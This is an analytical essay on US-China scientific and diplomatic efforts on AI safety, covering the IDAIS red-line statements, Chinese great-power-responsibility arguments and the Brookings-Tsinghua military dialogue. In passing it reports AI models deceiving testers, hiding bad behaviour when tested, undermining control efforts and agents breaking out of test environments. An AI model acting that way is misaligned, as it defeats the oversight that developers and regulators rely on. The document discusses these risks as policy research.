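Before the meeting, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists could sit down with each other (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). A Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. A conservative column, Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026), reported complaints that Zeng and Xue had lent legitimacy to China's "AI playbook".

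These critics mostly did not dispute Zeng's premise. They worried about China's influence. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quotes a columnist who could think of few scarier futures than one in which a totalitarian adversary shapes AI. Tegmark had given one reply to this worry at the meeting when he said that the country that wins a race to superintelligence is merely the first to lose control. The columnist would be right to care a great deal about who won if the winner could control what it built, but nobody has yet shown that it could.

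Some American commentators were friendlier. A writer for Common Dreams, a progressive website, called the assumption that superintelligence would always obey "an act of faith". Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI works with conservative audiences, did not object to talks but wanted Washington to hold them "from a position of strength".

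Sanders went further than his Chinese guests. On 11 May he urged Trump and Xi to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, and in September he announced a bill for a permanent ban (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). Under the open letter that Zeng supports, the ban would end once its conditions were met, and Zeng had told the meeting that he was not against powerful AI.

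The most favorable comments on the Chinese side came from people who already wanted talks. Xue's institute praised a "rare alignment" between the two countries' scholars. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, found the discussion largely sound. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), he proposed a joint committee of officials and outsiders to maintain shared tests for dangerous autonomy and power-seeking in AI systems. But Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), so Zeng's alarm is not typical of them.

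### Speculation and present harms

The main objection to Zeng is that he is speculating about a machine that does not exist and distracting from the harm AI does now. An article on the CISS website argues that nobody can convince everyone that the greatest risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, and that this uncertainty turns risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". Zeng hopes that rivals will come together because of their shared ignorance, but that ignorance also leaves each of them free to stress whichever danger suits it.

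Zeng rejects the idea that people must choose between addressing present and future dangers. He says that today's AI processes information without understanding it, and that people who think otherwise could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. He told Sanders about a journalist who refused to believe that AI has no emotions. In 2023 he objected to chatbots saying "I think", because there is no "I" in them, and warned against letting AI conduct negotiations between countries, where it might amplify deception and distrust. People who believe that a machine understands them are more likely to let it decide for them, which is one of the two ways he describes of losing control.

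He also told People's Daily that developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, repairing and retesting their own models. No comparable routine exists for superintelligence. That is a fair reason for some scientists to concentrate on it, though a regulator with a small staff still has to decide what to work on first.

If, as Zeng holds, today's AI understands nothing, it is not obvious why it should lead to superintelligence, which he expects to be conscious. But his warning doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system that fools its testers is hard to control whether or not it understands what it is doing. His hopes depend on consciousness much more, because he wants future AI to develop real empathy and moral intuition. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this part of "super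 co-alignment", a programme in which humans and AI adapt to each other.

The charge that loss of control is speculative has also weakened since 2023, as AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other systems. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, is impatient with "cult-like deference" to all-powerful computers but wants the two countries to slow the race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that even Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a warning in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Unlike Zeng, the journal did not call for slowing down.

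## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Zeng Yi has also signed at least three of the joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists produced at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). This series of meetings began in 2023 and had produced five statements by mid-2026. The series supports a different argument for official talks, namely that if experts from both countries can agree on what advanced AI must never do, diplomats can start from that agreement without first settling their political quarrels.

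### The people who meet and sign

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work at Tsinghua, where Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

The organiser since 2024 has been the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Its Chinese partners have been the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All three belong to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

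IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists who signed the first four statements. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, signed all four. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Geoffrey Hinton joined in 2024 and signed the second, third and fourth.

### From Oxford to Beijing

The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wrote that AI may endanger humanity's existence "in the coming decades" and asked governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies. They also asked for outside audits and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines, which they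 did not specify.

The scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang said governments and companies had to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering. Yao stressed working together "as a global community".

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the missing list. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 people signed. (Concordia AI promotes AI safety in China, and its head signed a later statement.) The full text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out five red lines:

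- Copying or improving itself: an AI system should not be able to do either without a person's explicit approval and help. This covers building a new system as capable as itself. A system that could spread copies to other computers would survive if someone switched off the original.
- Seeking power: a system should not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Helping to make weapons: a system should not make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
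- Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability as well as an act. A model able to launch a ruinous cyberattack would cross the line even if it never launched one. This is much stricter than most laws, which punish people for what they do, and it requires someone to measure the ability before anything goes wrong.

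The signatories said developers should have to show "convincingly" that their systems would not cross the lines, and suggested experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs as ways to do so. Under their proposal, countries would adopt matching rules, and a country that failed an international audit would lose access to world markets for its AI.

### Venice and the question of enforcement

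The third meeting, held in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A global public good benefits every country, including those that do not contribute to it, so each country is tempted to let others provide it.

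The signatories asked for agreements and institutions for emergencies, a framework under which developers prove to their own national authorities that their systems are safe, and research into ways of checking those proofs independently. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the emergency plans included incident reporting among countries.

Futurism complained that the scientists said plenty about reducing the risks but were relatively vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. That was a reasonable complaint about the Venice statement, but the next two statements were more specific.

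### Deception, and Andrew Yao's warning

In June 2025, a month before the fourth meeting, Yao warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", a remark MIRI quotes from the South China Morning Post. The scientists who met in Shanghai on 22–25 July, including Yao, wrote that some systems already had both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and supported this claim with examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as a change, since the earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future.

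Zeng also worries about models that hide bad behaviour when they recognise a test. Such models make it harder to check every other red line on the Beijing list. The Shanghai signatories therefore asked developers to test models before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. They also wanted red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate the checking, and research into systems that are safe by design.

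Yao said that month that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, according to *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). A programmer can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large trained model will behave. Yao won the Turing Award for work in the theory of computation, the field that produces such proofs, so he is especially well qualified to judge that they are missing. His expertise is less relevant to whether models will deceive people, which is a question for experiments.

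An academician's standing also gives him access to senior officials. Just before that summer's World AI Conference, Yao joined Hinton and Eric Schmidt in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official account does not specify which risks they discussed. Another academician, Zheng Nanning, had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. At the conference, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. Zheng had not spoken publicly about this before, which suggests that the concern has spread at least slightly beyond the usual signatories.

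### London and the turn to misuse

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was about people using AI to attack societies. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. The declaration's full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society").

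They predicted that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of a state within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They gave the United States and China "in particular" a responsibility to coordinate the response. Their proposals were practical:

- governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay, and they write this into a legal compact;
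- developers give trusted defenders early access so that they can repair weaknesses, and check the identity of anyone who uses the most dangerous models;
- the leading AI countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other;
- companies that make DNA to order have to screen every request for dangerous sequences.

The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the future risks. The change of subject probably makes the statement easier for officials to use, since both governments can worry about terrorists without accusing each other. The signatories saw a particular need for delays with powerful open-weight models, the kind that Fu Ying defended in Paris, so Yao and Zhang were endorsing a limit that would heavily affect their own country's companies.

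The London statement is hard to reconcile with the Beijing one. In Beijing in 2024, the signatories said that no AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself. Two years later in London, they reported that some systems could perform attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Those capabilities are very close to the red line, if not over it. Yet the London signatories asked for delays and identity checks, whereas the Oxford signatories had wanted an immediate shutdown. A defender of the London statement could answer that a person still has to start the attack, so the system is not acting by itself. Even so, companies had come that close to a red line without facing any consequences.

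### How agreement among scientists is supposed to help diplomats

Whether a model can copy itself to another computer is a factual question, so a sound test should give the same answer in Beijing as in Washington. The two governments have also argued at most of their meetings on AI about whether American export controls are fair, which is a political question. If scientists from both countries answer the factual questions together, officials can accept the answers and negotiate only about what to do. The Venice signatories thought the first international steps had shown that such cooperation is possible even when geopolitical relations are tense, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) ("AI safety is a 'global public good' and global cooperation is urgent").

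The model for these statements is Cold War cooperation on nuclear risk. The Beijing signatories recalled that scientists and governments had then worked together to help avert nuclear catastrophe, and Noema compared the Venice statement to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which eleven prominent intellectuals, most of them scientists, warned against nuclear war. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957. But the American and Soviet governments did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* argued sceptically that national power had driven nuclear cooperation, because the first countries with the bomb wanted to keep others from getting it. This history suggests that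 scientists can prepare workable terms for when governments want an agreement, but can do little to persuade governments to seek one.

The argument also depends on separating the facts from the politics, which is only partly possible with the Beijing list. Scientists can measure how much a model helps a novice with a virology task. But two governments could disagree for entirely political reasons about how much help is "substantial", how large a loss is "serious" and when a system gains influence "unduly".

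### Independence from the governments

The Chinese signatories are not very independent of their government. Besides Fu and Xue, who have official ties, two people who signed in Shanghai work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Chinese officials also attended the Beijing meeting, and a Financial Times report reposted on Slashdot described their attendance as a signal of "tacit official endorsement".

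Contact with Chinese officials weakens the statements as evidence of what Chinese scientists would conclude independently, but makes them a better guide to what Beijing will tolerate, which may matter more to American diplomats. The organisers have never hidden this contact. They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after the scientists agreed on them, and reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

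On the American side, by contrast, Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, and Washington has shown that it can ignore scientists. The United States backed Bengio's first International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the second in early 2026. Bengio confirmed the refusal in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) and called it "largely symbolic". That September the Americans nevertheless agreed with China to begin what they call a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

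### Whom the signatories represent

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, left Beijing impressed by the "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines (Silicon UK). But Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Ord were already among the best-known people warning about AI, as were Yao and Zeng. Their agreement shows that the worry exists in both countries, but not how common it is in either.

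The group of Chinese scientists involved in these statements is small. Of the roughly 15 signatories of the Shanghai statement based in China, five list a post at Tsinghua. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and traced a large part of them to 11 research groups. The number of papers had risen substantially but was still very low for a country that publishes more AI research than any other. The Carnegie Endowment describes the group behind CnAISDA, which overlaps heavily with the signatories, as "policy entrepreneurs", meaning people who push an idea until a government takes it up. The organisers of the joint statements invite senior scientists and do not claim to survey the profession.

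Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements, only five worked at companies that make leading models: two at Zhipu and one each at ByteDance, StepFun and the American company Anthropic. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google signed. A researcher's signature also doesn't bind their employer. The organisers have responded by going to the companies directly, and the scientists took their proposals to technology executives in Beijing and Shanghai.

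### Tests and adoption

China and the United States still have no test that both accept for any of the red lines. The Beijing signatories asked for methods of measurement before there was a real risk of a system crossing a line, and the Venice signatories asked for funding for verification research. Some of this work exists. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with red lines and earlier warning signs for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, and an accompanying report checked 18 large models against them. This is a serious effort by a Chinese laboratory that itself builds models, but an American regulator would have to take its results on trust.

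Yao, Zhang, Xue, Bengio and Russell also helped steer *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as work to be done. If the people who proposed the red lines think the science of measuring them is unfinished, governments can hardly enforce those lines yet.

Neither government has adopted the Beijing list, though the World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it discussed similar limits. The list does not include the one limit on AI that the two countries' leaders have jointly endorsed, human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Xi made his first known remark about loss of control of AI in particular, but DigiChina's *Forum* finds it unclear whether China's leaders mean the same thing by the term as safety researchers do. The day before Xi's remark, an essay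 in the Party's main theory journal used "human control" in a wider sense that includes preserving people's own judgement.

The US and Chinese governments have come closer to the Venice proposals. In September 2026 they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). This resembles the incident reporting the scientists asked for two years earlier, though officials could easily have borrowed the idea from military hotlines.

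## The argument from great-power responsibility

In London in April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate against AI-driven attacks. Less than a month later, a Chinese think tank went further and argued that no other country could lead the world to effective rules on AI. If that is right, the two countries owe it to everyone else to hold talks, because countries that alone can prevent a great harm have a duty to try.

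Most of this argument comes from two 2026 texts, an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) and an interview Xue Lan gave to People's Daily at the end of July. They share most of their premises, but Xue does not call for talks with Washington.

### CICIR's essay

*The Great Changes in the World*, an essay from CICIR's American studies institute, discusses how China and the United States can live with each other and calls for them to build stability in several areas, including AI. The institute published it on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began. CICIR is one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks and is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency.

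The researchers begin with the international order that followed the Cold War, which they think has collapsed without a replacement. The last two orders took shape only after world wars, so they think everyone has a stake in whether China and the United States can get along this time.

CICIR applies the same reasoning to AI. According to the summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, CICIR cites the International AI Safety Report to show that general-purpose AI is advancing fast, and gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. It warns that loss of control could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social domains. It claims that only China and the United States have the capacity, the resources and the ability to bring others to the table that are needed to move the world towards an effective system of rules.

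Mythos is an odd example for a warning about loss of control, because it is better evidence for the danger of misuse. JPMorganChase (2026) says it can find software vulnerabilities that the most advanced human experts had missed, and a criminal would want such a model even if it obeyed every instruction.

### From ability to duty

The argument is that AI beyond human control could do damage in every country, so the world needs rules that work everywhere. On this view, only China and the United States can get other countries to adopt such rules, and states with that much power have a duty to use it. Each is home to leading AI companies that the other cannot regulate, so neither can make such rules work alone and the two have to talk.

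The phrase "responsible major country" already implies that power brings duty, so a Chinese official would take the link for granted. The idea was common among Chinese scholars well before anyone applied it to AI. In *"特朗普现象"与中国的战略选择* ("The 'Trump phenomenon' and China's strategic choices"), Li Zhigang (2017) wrote that large powers bear a heavier responsibility for the world's future and that their choices often affect it more.

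But ability alone does not create a duty. A passer-by who can swim ought to rescue a drowning child because the child will otherwise die, nobody else is near and the rescue takes little effort or risk. CICIR thinks the harm from AI could be grave, which addresses the first condition. Its case for the second rests on the word "only", which is hard to defend. Countries that do not lead in AI can evidently convene those that do, since Britain brought both China and the United States to Bletchley Park in 2023. The safety report by Yoshua Bengio that CICIR cites came out of that summit.

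A weaker claim is much easier to defend. Rules that China and the United States both reject will not reach the most capable models, because companies in those two countries build nearly all of them. Xi made a similar point about world problems in general at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that cooperation between the two countries may not solve every problem, but that many would be hard to solve without it (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). On this view, an agreement between them is necessary but not sufficient, which is enough to justify talks but doesn't show that the two should lead everyone else.

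Another, more direct reason for the duty is that American and Chinese companies are creating the danger. A factory owner has to control the factory's smoke whether or not anyone else could clean the air. This argument would hold even if Britain or the United Nations were better placed to convene talks. It is less flattering to the two governments, though, and it would oblige each to start by controlling its own companies, before reaching any agreement with the other.

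### Xue Lan's interview

Xue Lan spoke to People's Daily around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Pekingnology (2026) published the interview in English. He divides AI risks into misuse, loss of control, and effects on different parts of society. Loss of control worries him most, and he says both it and misuse have begun to appear. He fears that AI could start improving itself continuously without engineers, because nobody would then know how capable it might become. He says societies had decades or even a century to absorb earlier technologies, but a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". When asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger of self-improvement but did not answer the question.

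Xue then connects capacity with responsibility, as CICIR does. China has many companies building advanced models and a large pool of talent, so it can act. It is also among the leaders of an industrial revolution for the first time. Britain and the other countries that led the earlier ones had to work out for themselves how to live with the new machines, and he thinks this task now falls to China.

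However, he puts political will ahead of capacity, and attributes that will to China's "strong sense of responsibility as a major country". In CICIR's argument, responsibility is a duty that follows from a country's position, so it also applies to the United States, and either country could fail to meet it. In this part of the interview, it is closer to a virtue that China already has, which makes it difficult to use as a standard for China's conduct, since China's own scholars have already said that China meets it.

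Xue differs from CICIR most clearly over the United States. He says that perhaps only the two countries have the resources to build the largest models, but that there is "little reason to expect more" from Washington at present, and that this makes China's leadership more important. Three months earlier, at Senator Sanders's meeting, he had proposed "safe zones" for cooperation between the two countries. He may have grown more pessimistic since then, or been speaking to a different audience. The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks, and Xue wants them to succeed, but his answer in July was unenthusiastic.

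The interview therefore reveals a gap in the argument for talks. If the two countries can only carry out their duty together, China has no obvious next step when Washington will not cooperate. Xue's version still gives China something to do in that case, but CICIR's argument must also assume that Washington can be persuaded.

The two texts also disagree about who can bring countries together. Xue says that the United Nations, which has 193 members, has the convening power and legitimacy to do so, and that a country that ignores a UN measure faces moral condemnation. He presents WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in July, as a way to turn UN principles into action.

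### Global rules that start with two countries

CICIR's claim implies that some global norms would begin as agreements between Chinese and American officials alone. If they agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident and how soon a government must report one, their countries' companies would have to follow the definition. Other governments, whose citizens use the same companies' models, might adopt it because writing a different one would be more trouble, and a UN body could later put it into a treaty. Sun Chenghao of CISS proposes a similar route for the two countries' understanding on nuclear weapons, which he wants to extend to the other nuclear powers and the UN.

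The attraction for China is that it would help write the rules from the first draft. A country that joins later can ask for amendments, but it usually has to argue using definitions that others chose.

The method has worked before. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. Nearly every state has since joined. China, which was not at the conference, denounced the treaty as a plot by two superpowers to protect their monopoly and did not join until 1992. Its diplomats should therefore understand why countries such as Brazil and Indonesia might distrust an AI agreement drafted by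 China and the United States.

The American president currently objects to the second half of the process. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly, two days before he received Xi in September, that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. He still agreed to more talks and to a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). So Washington will deal with Beijing but does not want the deal to grow into the global system that CICIR sees as the main reason to negotiate. Other countries could still copy the rules. But a Chinese negotiator who describes the talks as the start of global governance may make it harder to win support for them in Washington.

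### Equal rank with Washington

Xi himself paired ability with duty at the White House arrival ceremony, telling Trump that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". The Chinese wording in the official text of his remarks is closer to doctrine than the English. Where the English has "leading nations", the Chinese calls each country an AI *daguo*, or "major country", the same word as in "responsible major country". The Chinese also ties the two nouns more closely together in the phrase *you nengli ye you zeren*, "have the ability and also have the responsibility". But Xi did not say that one follows from the other, or that the duty belongs to these two countries alone.

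The point about responsibility was made in the public part of the visit and is not repeated in the official record of Xi and Trump's talks that day. In that record, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says that the two sides can continue their dialogue, should draw on each other's strengths and can jointly prevent misuse.

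Scholars and officials use each other's wording so freely that it can be hard to tell who is advising whom. On 19 May, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the "two leading AI powers" should work together for the "common welfare of the international community" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In June, CISS presented almost the same sentence as its own view in the introduction to its report on AI in the two countries.

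CICIR's essay, by contrast, called for a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" on 13 May, the day before Xi proposed that phrase to Trump as the new definition of the relationship, according to CISS's *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026). Asia Society's *China 5* reports that Beijing has treated the phrase as the summit's defining outcome. One day is too short for Xi to have picked it up from the essay. The researchers probably knew what was coming and wrote to prepare readers for it, in which case the essay is better evidence of what the leadership was ready to hear than of what independent experts had concluded.

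Like the phrase "responsible major country", the argument presents China as the equal of the United States. Gao Fei, of China Foreign Affairs University, is blunter about rank. According to Tracking People's Daily's *Gao Fei on Building a China-US Relationship* (2026), he holds that the wider dialogue between the two countries exists because Washington learned from Chinese strength that containment does not work. In his explanation, neither country acts from duty. With CICIR's language, China can claim the same rank while saying that it acts on behalf of others, which is easier for foreign governments to accept and hurts Washington's pride less.

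Some Chinese analysts also openly cite material interests. According to Sinocism's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), Huang Ping sees the AI talks as a brief chance for China to secure a place in global AI governance and in the most valuable parts of the industry, and thinks it risks being shut out for the long run otherwise. This may reassure Americans who doubt that governments act from duty, because a country that fears being shut out has a reason to keep attending the talks even when its leaders are not very worried about AI.

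### The equality of states

China also says that all states are equal, and it has been saying so for longer. In a June 2026 article on the May summit, the Shanghai weekly Xinmin (2026) recalled the March 2021 meeting in Alaska, where Chinese diplomats told the Americans that they were in no position to speak to China from strength. The magazine says that countries watching then understood that China and the United States were equals. It calls equality the proper rule between all states and traces it to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Premier Zhou Enlai put to an Indian delegation in December 1953. But if all states are equal, India or Brazil can ask why China and the United States should draft rules for them.

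The best defence is that equal states can carry unequal burdens. The UN Charter, for example, declares all members sovereign equals and also gives the Security Council, where China has a permanent seat and a veto, primary responsibility for peace. But the other members confer that responsibility and agree that the Council acts on their behalf. No one has given China and the United States a similar responsibility for AI. A duty the two countries announce for themselves is compatible with equality only if other states can later change or refuse what the two produce.

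Chinese speakers handle the problem in several ways, and none of them quite removes it. Xi varies the emphasis with the audience. He said in Shanghai in July that the questions AI raises need answers from "the whole international community" (Xinhua, *Full text* of the address, 2026), and two months later in Washington he spoke of two countries' responsibility. The two statements don't contradict each other, but a diplomat from a developing country would probably notice the difference. Da Wei and a co-author combine both ideas in the title of an academic article, which describes the present as a "dual-core, multipolar" era. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) recommends multilateral governance and then calls the two countries the "core players" whose conduct directly determines how AI governance develops.

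CICIR argues that the two countries should drive the international community towards a framework. The framework would presumably belong to everyone in the end, but other countries would still be following the two powers' lead. Xue's position raises less of this problem because he leaves legitimacy with the UN and does not ask for a two-power arrangement. He concedes that poorer countries may have a limited role at the technical frontier, but expects them to innovate in how they apply AI. Cai Cuihong does want talks with Washington, but insists that they must not turn global governance into a closed club.

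Another answer is to give the two powers duties towards developing countries. Sun and Sun (2024), in *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all*, written at CISS after the first official talks, say that the two governments should carry more responsibility than companies or civil society, including a common duty to help developing countries benefit from AI. They justify this duty by the catastrophic risks that misuse or loss of control would bring to all humanity. The inference is weak, since a danger to everyone is a reason to make AI safe but not obviously a reason to share its benefits. They give a better reason later in the article, which is that automation may take away the cheap-labour advantage that poorer economies depend on.

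### Whether responsibility costs anything

The third condition in the drowning-child comparison was that the rescuer would not have to give up too much. In the summary of its AI passage, CICIR does not say what China would have to give up. Global Times calls China "a responsible AI player." As evidence, it cites two steps China had already chosen to take, a voluntary safety framework from 2025 and the founding of WAICO.

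Asked what China gains from helping the Global South, Xue openly says that Chinese companies may deploy AI systems and build infrastructure there, and that on market terms this will bring them valuable growth. The recipients may well benefit too. But because this help also opens export markets, it does not show whether China would accept a loss to meet its responsibilities.

Sun and Sun come closest to saying what great-power responsibility would require China and the United States to give up. They want the two countries to build AI infrastructure jointly with developing countries, share computing resources with them, and help their AI industries run independently. Computing power is scarce, and China has less access to the best chips than the United States does, so sharing it would be a real sacrifice. Sun and Sun also suggest that the two governments discuss how to set up departments to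 detect AI risks and accidents, and guide their companies to share what they learn about preventing them. These steps would cost less money but require more disclosure.

China's record in the UN climate talks gives some reason for doubt. It emits more greenhouse gas than any other state, but it counts as a developing country in the talks and has resisted any binding obligation to pay for other countries' efforts. Beijing has stressed how much it differs from rich countries when accepting a duty would cost it money, yet it is content to be grouped with the United States on AI.

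If China has the responsibility to manage AI as well as the capability, American officials could test how seriously it takes that responsibility by asking it to run the pre-release hacking tests that the London scientists proposed and to share the results. Chinese officials could reply that the United States has the same responsibility, and ask for the equivalent from American companies. Neither government would enjoy the exchange, but each would have specific terms to accept or refuse.

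## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the danger of accidental escalation

The dialogue between CISS and Brookings has concentrated on the danger that military AI malfunctions in China or the United States and the other country mistakes the malfunction for an attack. The argument from great-power responsibility is that the two countries should act on behalf of the rest of the world, but a government can want to avoid this danger without feeling any duty to other countries.

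### How it began and who takes part

After Tsinghua held a special session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019, Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian recounted this in a public discussion among participants, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue for Brookings, recalled the organisers' fear that each country would build up military AI without understanding the other's intentions, which could lead to a conflict neither wanted. The organisers began with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had started between rivals and then spread.

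The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) called the fear of an arms race overblown, since armed forces were spending fairly little on AI and seemed to be adopting it much as they had adopted computers. But it considered the risks of military AI real, and that is enough to justify the dialogue.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024). The teams meet about twice a year, usually in a third country, and moved online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American side. The Chinese team listed in Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) includes two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University, a specialist in military law and a scholar from CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security.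 The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Brookings and Tsinghua both invite official observers and send summaries to their governments.

### Inside the sessions

The teams kept the dialogue private at first, and Meserole thought the privacy and the dinners outside the meetings did a lot to build trust. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. He found the memos about AI system failures the most useful. A country that thinks its rival hasn't noticed these failures expects the rival to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and is tempted to hurry too. Once the teams had read each other's memos, neither could say that its counterparts didn't understand the technology.

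The teams also act out crises. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that real cases of military AI were scarce, so the teams invented scenarios with autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios around accidents that could have happened to either country. In some games, Chinese and American participants played on the same team, so they could discuss a mistake without defending their own government. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, which showed each side what the other feared most.

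Participants are fairly frank about the dialogue's limits. Xiao said that new sanctions made the sessions harder. Schneider observed that the United States had published policies on how its forces may use AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The two teams agreed on the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons before Xi and Biden endorsed it in 2024. Kahl was proud of that endorsement, but the sequence does not show that the presidents got the idea from the teams.

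### Two glossaries

Early on, the teams found they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans 42, and a working group reached what Tsinghua CISS calls "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao was encouraged that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

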